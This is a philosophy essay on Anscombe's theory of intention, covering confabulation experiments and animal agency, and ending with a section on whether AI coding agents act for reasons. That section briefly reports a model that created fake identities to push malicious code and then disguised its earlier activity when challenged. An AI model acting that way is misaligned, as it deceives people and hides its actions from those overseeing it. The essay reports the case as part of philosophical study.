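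On this view, the farmer is driving to Hereford because he is buying a Jersey. He isn't visiting his sister, so the visit can't be why he is driving. This seems to meet Davidson's challenge without mentioning causes. But suppose the farmer decides to have tea with his sister in the afternoon, since he will be in Hereford anyway. If intending to do something is being on the way to doing it, he is now on the way to having tea as well as to buying a cow, and the drive is a stage of both. Yet he isn't driving to Hereford in order to have tea, since he would never have made the trip for that. For a larger action to give his reason for driving, he must be driving *because* he is engaged in that action, and not merely as a stage of it. Thompson has not yet told us what this "because" means.

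Setiya raises a further difficulty about mistakes. Someone sets out to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turning. He can no longer walk home by the shortest route, so it is hard to see how he could still be in the middle of doing so. But walking home by that route still explains why he is hurrying down this street, and it seems to explain this because it is what he intends.

George Wilson and Carl Ginet developed teleological accounts, which treat the idea of acting in order to achieve something as basic and don't try to explain it by causes. Mele objected that an intention can accompany a movement without affecting it. The thief might notice that he is trembling and think, "Good, that will do as the signal." He now intends his trembling to give the signal, but his nerves alone still cause it, so Mele thinks that teleological accounts must add that the intention has some effect.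 Setiya replies on their behalf that they don't analyze an action as a movement plus an accompanying intention. Their defenders can simply say that the thief isn't trembling *in order to* give the signal.

The same reply applies to the farmer, who is driving in order to buy a cow and not in order to have tea. This is true, but we knew it before Davidson asked his question. Setiya thinks teleological accounts also need to explain why anyone who drives somewhere in order to buy a cow must want to buy one and believe that driving there will help. Causal theorists can explain this easily, because they think the want and the belief cause him to drive.

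A causal theorist could also treat the relation between an intention and the action that carries it out as basic, rather than analyse it. Setiya asks whether the project of explaining intentional action by a mental state would survive this. Perhaps it would, but the theorist could no longer complain that Wilson's "in order to" is unexplained. Davidson would still have one advantage, because the farmer's thoughts about the cow must make some difference to where the van goes, or he would be like Wittgenstein's leaves in the wind. Anscombe can accept this, since she denies only that such influence is what makes the cow his reason. But she says little about how the influence works, and "in that he wanted a cow" doesn't explain how wanting one makes his hands turn the wheel.

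## What if the agent gives the wrong reason?

Anscombe's test depends on how people answer the question "Why?", but people lie, deceive themselves and make mistakes. The farmer who says he is driving to Hereford to buy a cow might not be giving his real reason. Anscombe raises this problem in §25, where she notes that a man can make up his answer to a question as easily as he can make a little speech to himself. She replies that the test needs his truthful answer, whether he gives it or only would give it. She then has to explain how anyone could tell whether an answer is truthful.

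### Checking the pumper's story

The regular pumper says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his usual job. We can check part of this. Pumping must really be his usual job, and he mustn't do anything outside it that helps the poisoning unless he can give an acceptable explanation. Suppose an inhabitant is about to notice something odd at the water source, and the pumper calls him away. If we ask the pumper why, he needs a credible answer other than "To stop him seeing." The more such incidents there are, the harder it is to believe that he did nothing in order to help the poisoning.

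Anscombe thinks his story might still be true. He could say that the poison was already in the water, that its discovery would have meant enormous trouble, and that he did whatever was least trouble for himself. He would then have distracted the witness to keep the poisoning secret, but he still wouldn't have been pumping to kill anyone. So the check doesn't prove that he is a poisoner, though it does reveal an intention he left out of his first answer.

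Checks like this work because someone with an aim usually has reason to do several things about it. They fail when the aim makes no difference to what he does. Anscombe compares a man who doesn't care whether the household dies with one who is glad to help kill them simply by carrying on with his job. The two may act and look alike. Each may only have grunted when he realised the water was poisoned, but meant something different by it. At this point, she says, only what the man himself says is a sign of his intention, and people may dispute whether he is sincere. But she doesn't let the hired man deny intending what he chose as a means to his pay.

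If what the man says is a sign, Anscombe says little about what it is a sign of. She quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "the whole history of the incident" justifies a person's shame at an intention. This describes well how we judge most cases, but the histories of these two men may differ only in a grunt and in what each would say about it.

### Deceiving oneself

A self-deceived man sincerely gives the wrong reason for what he does. Speaks thinks Anscombe cannot deal with this case. The man acts intentionally but has a false belief about why, so Speaks concludes that an agent's knowledge of why he acts can't be part of what makes his action intentional. This refutes the definition Speaks drew from §§5–8, but Anscombe didn't hold that definition. An agent can accept that the question "Why?" applies and still answer it falsely. Kietzmann's Adrian, for example, deceives himself about why he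 is giving Betty money but doesn't deny that he is giving it intentionally.

The test has trouble with other descriptions of what Adrian is doing. If he is giving the money to appear generous, then he is showing off, apparently intentionally. But if we ask him why he is showing off, he will reply indignantly that he isn't. He is as sincere as the gardener who didn't know he was spraying grass killer, and he seems to refuse the question in the same way. So the test seems not to count his showing off as intentional, even though that is the most important description of what he is doing.

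Anscombe's checks work as well on self-deception as on lying because they are based on what Adrian does. He may give money only when other people are in the room, and sulk if nobody mentions it afterwards. If a friend points this out and he admits that he wanted to be admired, we'd say that he has now given the truthful answer, and that it was already true when he denied it. So the truthful answer has to be the one Adrian would give if he stopped deceiving himself, even if he sincerely gives a different one now.

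This rescues the test but makes it less useful as an explanation of intention. To know which of Adrian's possible answers is honest, we must already have some idea of what he intends. If cases like his are rare, Anscombe can treat them as exceptions to a practice in which people's answers are generally right, but some psychologists have argued that such cases are common.

### Four pairs of stockings

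In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed evidence that people are poor at explaining their own judgments and behaviour. In their best-known demonstration, which looked like a consumer survey, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A survey of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also showed a preference for the right.

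They also had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising a related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain themselves judge what would plausibly have caused a response like theirs, rather than looking inward. An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows supports this. Women read a job applicant's file, rated her, and said how far their ratings depended on things like her looks or her spilling coffee. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how these things would affect their own ratings. The guesses closely matched the women's reports, with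 correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were very accurate about what affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence. But the women's reports about why they liked her correlated at −0.31 with what had actually affected their liking.

It is less clear that the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. Suppose a woman chose the right-hand pair and said it was sheerer. It wasn't, but if it seemed sheerer to her, she did choose it because she thought it was sheerer, just as the woman with the apple tree let down her neighbour's tyres because she thought he had poisoned it. The position of the stockings may have made that pair seem sheerer, but she made no claim about that until the interviewer raised it, and her mistake was then about a cause. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and “Real” Reasons*, argues that psychologists have often confused people's reasons with causes of this kind. People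 frequently give the right answer about the considerations they acted on, but are largely unaware of why those considerations struck them as reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), published in *Philosophy*, makes the related criticism that readers of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

The psychologists could reply that she may have pointed to the right-hand pair out of habit and only then looked for something to say about it, so that its sheerness was never her reason. The experiment can't settle this, because nobody asked her what she thought of the stockings before she chose. It also doesn't test Anscombe's claims directly, because the interviewers asked which pair was the best quality, and their "Why?" was therefore a request for evidence. Nisbett and Wilson allow that another influence may have mattered more than position, and that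 people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that people know their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans" better than observers do, and Anscombe's agents mostly need to know their plans.

The detergent experiment is more awkward for Anscombe's account of mental causes. The student had no reason for thinking of "Tide"; it just came to mind. When he reported what had brought it to mind, he left out the words he had memorised. Anscombe can reply that a mental cause is only what he would report, so the memorised words were not one, but then his report may tell us very little about what produced the thought.

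### Choosing a home

More recent evidence suggests that people know a good deal about what they base their choices on. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In the main studies, people made a hundred choices between two homes to rent, or two films, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they worked out from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

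Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Morris and colleagues therefore showed observers all of someone's choices and paid them to work out how much weight that person had given each factor. The observers did noticeably worse than the people who made the choices. This counts against the view that people explain themselves only as an outsider would.

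The result is also closer to Anscombe's subject than the stockings are, because a person can see the size of a home as a reason to rent it. But some people's reports were worse than chance, and only between a third and a half of people correctly identified the shortcuts they had used. The researchers had also told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which people seldom do in ordinary life. The studies show that people can know their reasons quite well when the options are clear and they are paying attention.

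### The wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual people giving reasons that could not have been theirs. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 13% of 354 swaps, and in no more than 26% when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed. They noticed no more often when the two faces were less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a trick.

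In an earlier version on a computer screen, people missed most of the swaps even though an eye-tracker confirmed that they had looked at the faces both before and after choosing. The effect also occurs with jam and tea, where people noticed no more than half of the swaps even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought psychologists had constantly cited but not built on.

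Some people defended the swapped photograph by mentioning a feature that only that face had. If someone chose a blonde woman and then says he chose her for her dark hair, he is wrong about his reason, not just about some hidden cause, so Sandis's distinction doesn't help here. But his mistake is about something he has already done. When he pointed at the blonde woman, he presumably knew which face he was pointing at, and that he was pointing to show which he preferred. The trick misled him about his choice afterwards. Anscombe's claims about practical knowledge concern what people are doing at the time, so this experiment doesn't refute them.

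However, the man has also accepted a question that doesn't apply. He gives a reason when asked "Why did you choose her?", although he didn't choose her. By Anscombe's test, he didn't intentionally choose the dark-haired woman, because the description has to be true of what he did. So a person's sincere acceptance of the question doesn't always show that it applies.

Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those they gave for their real choices. Two answers can sound alike and have different sources, so this doesn't establish the radical interpretation that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which people usually make up their reasons and we need a special argument to believe that they ever report them truthfully. Some people even gave their original reason for the wrong face, saying they had chosen a solemn woman because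 she smiled. But the finding does matter for the last part of §25. Where we have only the pumper's word, we are likely to judge it by how confidently and fully he speaks, and in this study neither confidence nor detail distinguished the real reasons from the invented ones.

Few people said they had no idea why they had chosen the face, though Anscombe allows such answers. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* suggests that people invent reasons instead because they feel obliged to be able to explain their attitudes by their reasons, and want to have met this obligation. If so, the practice of asking "Why?" produces some of the false answers.

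### The chicken shed

Some strange false explanations come from people who have had the main connection between the halves of their brain cut, usually to treat severe epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech, and each half sees only what appears on the opposite side of the visual field. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes showing a chicken claw to the left half of a patient known as P.S. and a snow scene to the right half. From a set of pictures in front of him, P.S. picked a chicken with his right hand and a snow shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

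P.S. knew that he had picked the shovel, but the half of his brain that answered seems to have learned this by watching his left hand. By Anscombe's standard, he should have refused the question, like the person who notices she has operated the traffic lights. Instead, he answered as if he had chosen the shovel for a reason he could state. We might say that he did have a reason, the snow, but that the part of him that could speak didn't know it. Either way, Anscombe's account assumes that whoever answers for an action is the one who did it, and it is hard to say whether that is true here.

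This exception is serious but very unusual. According to Discover's *The last of the split-brain patients*, only a dozen or so people have taken part in the many studies of this kind. Gazzaniga proposes that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of behaviour that began elsewhere in the brain. If everyone has one, anybody might explain an action this way when the real reason is unavailable. It wouldn't follow that the real reason is usually unavailable, since most people have the connection that P.S. had lost.

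A few patients could read commands with the right half of the brain, and Gazzaniga flashed the word "laugh" to that half. One patient laughed and explained, "You guys come up and test us every month." He was wrong about the mental cause of his laughter. When the word was "walk", a patient would get up to leave, and might say that he was going into the house to get a Coke. That was not why he stood up, but it could still become his reason for walking on. We could check by telling him that there was no Coke in the house. If he sat down again, or asked whether there was anything else to drink, then getting a drink had by then become his reason for walking.

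## Can animals that cannot answer "Why?" act intentionally?

We can't tell a cat anything about the bird it is creeping towards, the way we can tell a man that there is no Coke in the house. If we ask the cat why it is creeping, it can't accept the question or refuse it by saying that it didn't know what it was doing. So Anscombe's test seems to imply that the cat isn't acting intentionally.

Anscombe says in §2, and again in §47, that animals can have intentions although they can't express them. Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, finds this odd, because on his reading she thinks humans can have an intention only if they can express it. He sees this as a real puzzle about what intention is, not just a slip of hers.

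### The cat and the bird-lime

Anscombe explains in §47 that we describe what animals do in the same way as what people do. The cat is crouching and slinking along with its whiskers twitching, and in doing this it is stalking a bird. "Stalking a bird" is a wider description of the same movements, as "operating the pump" is a wider description of moving one's arm up and down. A wider description isn't enough to show intention. Marcus points out that the right ventricle of the heart pumps blood into an artery in order to get it to the lungs, but nobody thinks the ventricle intends this. Anscombe also mentions that the cat perceives the bird, and what the cat does if it catches the bird. We naturally ask why the cat is crouching like that, and because the cat can't answer, someone watching replies, "It's stalking that bird; see, its eye is fixed on it."

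Anscombe returned to animals in "Under a Description", where she considered the objection that a creature without language can't intend anything under a description. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, quotes her reply. A bird lands on a twig to peck at some seed, but a trapper has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance. The bird wanted to land on the twig but not on bird-lime. Its one landing was intentional under the first description but not under the second. Anscombe thinks the objector must be imagining that the description is somehow written inside the agent. But we supply the descriptions, so the bird doesn't need any thoughts about them.

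The case of the man who saws Smith's plank is similar, but Anscombe decides it by what he knows and the bird's by what it wants. She therefore has to explain what it is for an animal to want something.

### The dog at the door

In §36 Anscombe says that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. Her example is a dog that smells a piece of meat on the other side of a door, scratches round the door's edges and snuffles along the bottom. The dog's wanting, she says, involves both moving towards the meat and knowing, or at least having the opinion, that the meat is there. A plant on a windowsill bends towards the light but perceives nothing, so we don't say that it is trying to get to the light. Anscombe holds that only creatures with sensation can try to get things.

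She also thinks that we can't describe perception without mentioning what a creature does. If the difference between red and green never affected what an animal did, we would have no reason to say that the animal could see it. An animal needn't act on everything it perceives. A dog that has just eaten may smell the meat and stay in its basket. But we understand what it is for a dog to smell meat partly by knowing what a hungry dog would do about it.

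The dog eats the meat when the door opens, so nobody needs to ask it for a desirability characterisation. The man who said he wanted a pin, by contrast, put it down and forgot it. Wanting becomes more complicated when the thing wanted doesn't exist yet or the agent has no particular one in mind. Anscombe mentions a man who wants a wife; there may be no woman he is moving towards, as the dog moves towards the meat, so we can say what he wants only by describing it. This is one reason to suspect that people's intentions depend on language in a way that a dog's do not.

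### Why stalking doesn't express an intention

In §647 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked what the natural expression of an intention is, and told his reader to look at a cat stalking a bird. Anscombe thinks he was wrong, because she holds that intentions are always expressed by convention, either in language or in gestures with an agreed meaning. She says we might as well call a car's stalling an expression of its being about to stop as call the cat's movements an expression of intention.

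This disagreement could be about the word "expresses". Mikel Burley suggested that the cat displays its intention but can't choose to reveal it, so whether it "expresses" the intention depends on whether the word means displaying or choosing to reveal. Richter replies that Anscombe can agree with all of this. She claims that emotion has natural expressions and intention doesn't, and a frightened cat doesn't choose to reveal its fear either.

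*Emotions, intentions and their expressions* (Aucouturier, 2021) gives a better explanation. Someone who sees a spider and shouts "I'm scared!" is doing much the same as if she had jumped and screamed. But "I'm going to the cinema tonight" describes something that is going to happen and will turn out true or false. It doesn't take the place of any such behaviour. If the bird flies off, the cat has failed to catch it but hasn't said anything false. Wittgenstein made a similar point when he remarked that there is no cry of intention.

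Richard Moran and Martin Stone also emphasise that words can set a standard for an action in a way that behaviour can't. If I say what I am going to do, you can use my statement to judge whether I did it correctly. They claim that the cat's movements indicate only what it actually goes on to do. Martin Gustafsson objects that a bird that lands on bird-lime shows by its behaviour that it was after something else. If only words could set the standard, we could ascribe any intention we liked to an animal, and its intentions would be our fiction.

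In the abstract of his 2012 lecture *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, Gustafsson says that the cat's stalking is itself a step towards catching the bird, whereas saying that one is going to do something usually isn't a step towards doing it. The cat's intention exists only in what it does, so there is nothing separate for the stalking to express. To explain how we know what an animal is after, he appeals to what is good for animals of its kind. Richter thinks this is unnecessary, because we can see that a dog is trying to eat chocolate even though chocolate can poison dogs. Biology may help if the behaviour is puzzling, as it would be if a sea eagle seemed to be pecking at seed, but usually we can just look. Richter seems right about how we tell what an animal is after. If someone doubts that the dog is after the chocolate, we can move the chocolate to another table and see whether the dog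 follows.

### The same intention, without the words

Richter concludes that it is misleading to treat human and animal intention as different things. Animals can't say what they intend, as people can, but their intentions may still be plain to see. He relies on Anscombe's remark that a bird's lack of language "has no bearing" on whether its action was intentional under a description. On this view, an observer who answers "Why?" for a cat gives the same kind of information as a person who answers truthfully for herself.

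Experiments can sometimes show that the observer's answer is wrong. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* describes work with rats that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson discussed in 1993. Rats will press a lever to get food and run to the place where food usually arrives. If pressing the lever no longer produces food, they press it less. But if running to the feeding place *prevents* the food from arriving, they keep running there anyway. These rats resemble the woman who still went upstairs for her camera after hearing that it was in the cellar. So "To get food" seems a good answer to why a rat is pressing the lever but a poor answer to why it is running, though both would look purposeful to a casual observer.

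The experimenters also made the rats associate sugar with nausea. The rats soon became less inclined to approach the place where the sugar arrived, but they kept pressing the lever for it until they had tasted it again. Hurley says that they had to be reminded that they no longer liked it. We can't easily say whether the rats were still pressing to get sugar or only from habit, and they can't tell us, as a person could, that they had forgotten.

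Two men at the pump can have different intentions even if they behave exactly alike, but it is hard to imagine this of two cats. If two cats stalking a bird behave alike, and would behave alike whatever happened to the bird, we have no use for the idea that their aims differ. So even if Richter is right that cats have intentions in the ordinary sense, language seems to make possible some intentions that cats could not have.

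### Does language change intention itself?

Marcus argues that language changes intention more deeply than this. He takes up Matthew Boyle's idea that the capacity for speech transforms the agency we share with animals rather than merely adding to it. Gustafsson finds the same idea in Anscombe, who wrote that human life transposes animal powers "to a new key". Aucouturier quotes another essay, in which Anscombe says that in one sense of "action" neither dogs nor children are capable of it. These remarks pose a difficulty for Richter's view, though Anscombe could consistently hold that animals act in one sense and that only older human beings act in another.

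Aucouturier accepts that people have practical knowledge of what they are doing and animals don't, but Marcus rejects this. He points out that Anscombe says only that the cat can't *express* any knowledge of its own action. She says the same about its intentions, which she thinks it has. Marcus also argues that the cat must know it is stalking the bird. It chooses a route that keeps it out of the bird's sight *because* it is stalking, and an agent can act in light of a fact only if it knows that fact.

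This argument isn't convincing. The cat must know where the bird is, and perhaps that the bird will fly away if it sees a cat. If the cat also wants the bird, that seems enough to explain its route. We need not suppose that it also takes account of the fact that it is stalking. Marcus, however, thinks that if the cat had no such knowledge of what it is doing, we would be using "intentional" in two unrelated senses, which he hopes to avoid.

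Marcus finds the real difference between humans and other animals in what Anscombe calls a purely interior intention. A woman can decide on Monday to catch a mouse on Friday and do nothing about it in the meantime. A cat can't put its intention aside like this. It struggles or waits to pounce if we hold it back, but a cat that does nothing at all about the mouse isn't trying to catch it. Marcus explains this by saying that human intentions are judgments about what to do, which people can keep while thinking about other things and can also examine and criticise.

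Marcus uses this to explain a kind of irrationality that he thinks is unique to people. Alan, a graduate student, has been offered a wonderful job on condition that he submits his dissertation in the morning. At three o'clock, in despair over the last changes, he pours a pot of coffee over his laptop and destroys the only copy. According to Marcus, Alan still wants the job and still knows that he needs the dissertation to get it, but he has lost sight of this for a moment. If a cat stood up and strolled noisily towards a bird, we'd say that it had given up or didn't know the bird would hear, not that it still intended to catch the bird but had lost sight of its aim.

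This contrast is persuasive but less sharp than it looks. Marcus counts waiting and hiding as things an animal does in order to catch its prey. Suppose a cat leaves a mouse hole to have a drink and goes straight back. Marcus could say either that it was still hunting the mouse while it drank or that it stopped hunting and then started again. If he can always say one or the other, it is unclear what a cat would have to do to show that it had put an aim aside. He allows that some animals may share our form of agency, since his purpose is to distinguish two forms of agency, not to sort species.

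When a cat paws open a cupboard and we explain that it knows where the treats are, Marcus thinks our explanation falls between two other kinds. One kind gives a reason why something happened but not a reason the thing itself had, as when we explain why a house collapsed. In the other, an agent gives her own reason, as when a woman tells us why she opened a drawer. Marcus admits that he can't fully say what the intermediate kind is. He holds that to explain an action is to speak for the agent, and he finds it puzzling how anyone can speak for a creature that could never have given the explanation itself.

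### Acting with a purpose but not for a reason

Other philosophers would remove the puzzle by denying that the cat has a reason. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes actions that occur because they are reasonable from those that occur because the agent thinks they are. On this view, infants, dogs and rats act only in the first way. They respond to reasons but never think of them as reasons, and they care only about the outcome. Adults often act this way too. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether she hopes to reach it in time or hopes the driver will see her and wait. *Can Animals Share Agency* (2013) similarly holds that people and many animals act from perception and desire, but that only people can also think about what they have reason to do.

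An observer who says that the cat is crouching in order to catch the bird then correctly states the purpose of the crouching, but she doesn't report a consideration that the cat saw as favouring it. If Anscombe's question "Why?" asks for such a consideration, it doesn't apply to the cat, and the observer has answered a different question with the same wording.

Davidson went further and denied that animals without language have any thoughts. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. We say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, if the oak is the oldest. He doubts that the dog can think of something as a tree unless it has many other beliefs about trees, such as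 that they grow and need water. Nothing the dog does seems to show that it has these beliefs.

Davidson's main argument is about surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty it and find nothing. I am surprised because I realise that my belief was false. Davidson thinks that a creature has beliefs only if it can be surprised in this way, and so only if it understands the difference between what it believes and what is true. He thinks a creature can get this understanding only by communicating with another creature about things they both perceive, though he admits that he can't prove this step. Since he explains intentional action by what the agent wants and believes, a creature with no beliefs can't act intentionally, and the observer's answer is at best a convenient way of predicting what it will do.

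### Replies to Davidson

The doubtful step in Davidson's argument is the claim that having a false belief requires the idea of a false belief, which comes before the step he admitted he couldn't prove. A dog that finds no meat behind the door may sniff about and try the kitchen. It has made a mistake and corrected it, seemingly by attending to the meat, not by reflecting on its own beliefs. Davidson would say that the dog was only startled or disappointed. But then he needs to explain why a false belief should require the idea of one, when someone can have a fever without knowing what a fever is.

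Hurley accepts two of Davidson's conditions for acting on a reason. The agent must be able to combine ends and means flexibly, using different means to the same end as its perceptions change, and it must be able to make mistakes. But she denies that it needs general concepts or the ability to interpret others. She imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B, and B dominate C, and infers that A dominates C, though it has never seen those two together. The same monkey might be unable to make this kind of inference about which trees have more fruit. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality". The monkey has reasons of its own for what it does among other monkeys, even if it can't apply the same reasoning anywhere else.

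Hurley has more difficulty explaining how an animal can make a mistake. A thermostat also adjusts what it does to reach a target, but nothing about its adjustments determines whether it has made a mistake in pursuing one target or succeeded in pursuing another. She suggests that an animal's evolutionary history and surroundings determine what its behaviour is for, and so what counts as a mistake, though she admits that she has no conclusive argument for this. Her suggestion resembles Gustafsson's appeal to biology. Richter's objection doesn't refute it, because he was asking how we can tell what an animal is aiming at, while Hurley is asking what makes it true that the animal has made a mistake.

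Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), argues that we recognise animals as agents before we have any theory of belief. For her, an agent has some point of view of its own, can move its body and settle how it moves, and can rightly be said to want, perceive and try, at least in simple forms. A dog can meet these conditions even if we can't say exactly what it believes about oaks. This fits well with Anscombe's view that we can call the bird's landing on the twig intentional without deciding whether we can ascribe beliefs to it.

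Steward's argument supports animal agency but doesn't show that animals act for reasons. Glock (2019), in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*, argues that they do. He holds that reasons are objective conditions, not states of mind, and that being able to act for a reason differs from being able to reflect on it. So the meat behind the door can be the dog's reason for scratching, even if the dog never thinks of it as a reason. Maria Alvarez replied in 2022 that an agent acting for a reason must appreciate that some fact favours the action, and that most animals can't grasp facts because facts have the structure of sentences. Niederl, in *Why did the chicken really cross the road*, answers that the reason could be a situation, which has no such structure. Niederl adds that there is some evidence that animals respond when new information undermines what they had taken to be so. In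 an earlier paper, *Practical Animal Reasoning* (2021), Niederl argued that some animals can even conceive of reasons as reasons.

Part of this dispute is about how much acting "for a reason" requires. Keil notes that writers on animal minds often rely on qualifications such as "at least rudimentary kinds of", and Hurley says she could restate her own view by giving animals rudimentary concepts. Anscombe offers a more definite criterion, namely whether the agent gives up a reason that proves mistaken, as the woman with the apple tree had to. The dog does something similar if it stops scratching when the smell of meat has gone. But we can't argue with the dog about its reason the way we can with the guest who hung up his hat. If the dog's owner says it is scratching because it smells meat, we can object that this is a poor reason for ruining a door, and the owner may agree, but the objection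 can make no difference to the dog.

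## What would an artificial system need in order to act for reasons?

A dog scratching at a door plainly wants the meat behind it but can't tell us so. A language model, an AI system that developers train to continue text, answers readily and at any length when we ask why it did something, but it's unclear whether the model did anything intentionally and whether its answer gives a reason it acted on.

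This doubt is easier to examine when a language model is used for more than conversation. Developers can connect the model to software tools that run some of its output as commands and return the results as text. People call such a system an agent, but calling it that doesn't show that it acts.

Suppose a hotel company tells a coding agent to release its new booking program. The program must pass some automatic tests before it can be released, and it fails one that checks that a guest can book fourteen nights. Line 212 of the program accepts only bookings of fewer than fourteen. The agent changes the line to accept fourteen or fewer, runs the tests again and starts the release. If we ask why it is editing line 212, it answers, "To make the booking test pass." If we ask why it is making the test pass, it answers, "So that the release can go ahead."

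Anscombe's account sets four requirements for what lies behind these answers. First, the edit should belong to an order of means and ends. Second, the agent should have practical knowledge of what it is doing. Third, it should want something. Fourth, if what it does doesn't match what it set out to do, the mistake should be in the action. Few people would now deny that such systems meet the first requirement, but the other three are disputed.

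### An order of means and ends

The agent edits the line to make the test pass, and makes the test pass to get the program released. We can see this without relying on its answers, because if the first edit doesn't work, it tries another, much as the farmer would borrow his brother's van if his own wouldn't start.

Until recently, there was good reason to doubt that language models could keep up such a series for long. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) described them as very limited at complex planning and warned that small errors would accumulate if nobody corrected them. An agent that got 98% of a cake recipe right might still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. This no longer fairly describes the best systems. As of late 2026, coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

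There is also evidence of planning inside the models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. (2026) altered models' internal states at the end of one line of verse, which changed both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. The effect appeared even in fairly small models.

Agents also find means that nobody suggested. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a case disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute. While pursuing a goal in a cybersecurity test, an unreleased Anthropic model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

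An order of means and ends isn't enough for intention, however, since even the heart's pumping has one.

### Testing for an aim without asking

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formally define the intention with which a system acts by comparing its action with another it could have taken. The system intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that the other action would also cause it would make that action at least as good for the system.

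We can try this on the coding agent by scoring its results. Suppose that a release is worth 10 points to it, and that editing the line costs 1 point in effort. The agent scores 9 if it edits the line and 0 if it leaves the line alone, because then the release doesn't happen. Any change to the file also sends an automatic email to a programmer called Maria, which is worth nothing to the agent. We now guarantee one outcome at a time, whatever the agent does, and see what it would score by leaving the line alone.

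| Guaranteed outcome | Score for editing | Score for leaving the line alone | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking test passes | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| The release goes ahead | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| Maria gets an email | 9 | 0 | No |

The definition picks out the two outcomes that the agent mentioned when we asked it why, and leaves out the side effect. It also matches Anscombe's view of the regular pumper. He would still have to pump to earn his wages even if someone else were certain to poison the household, so he doesn't intend the poisoning.

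Some actions have more than one aim. Suppose that the edit also makes the program faster, which is worth another 5 points, so that editing now scores 14. Leaving the line alone scores 10 if we guarantee only that the test passes, and 5 if we guarantee only the extra speed. Neither is enough, but guaranteeing both brings the score to 15, which is. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a group of outcomes to be intended together, provided that no smaller group within it would be enough. This condition excludes Maria's email, because adding it to the group makes no difference.

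These calculations assume that we know what the agent values and what it expects to happen. Usually we don't, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour alone. We bring about the outcome ourselves and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply this to a program that other researchers had trained to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still carried on to the end, so it had not been running just to get the coin. Another version, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

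This kind of experiment doesn't rely on the system's answers, so it can reveal an aim that those answers would hide. Suppose two coding agents both say they are editing line 212 so that guests can book fourteen nights. We arrange for the booking test to pass even though the fault is still there. If one agent now leaves the line alone and the other still corrects it, only the second was trying to help the guests. We could test the aim of Anscombe's man at the pump in the same way, by telling him that the poison won't work and watching how he reacts.

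It can be hard to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence mentioned C-4. Another possibility is that it recognised this from the start, but the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. With a coding agent, we can often avoid this problem by changing the program rather than the instructions.

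More generally, the behavioural version may be too easy to satisfy. If we warm a room with a fire, the thermostat stops switching on the heating, so by this test it seems to have intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very wide range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent. But this leaves open what we mean when we say that a thermostat or a coding agent has an aim.

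### Explaining what the agent does

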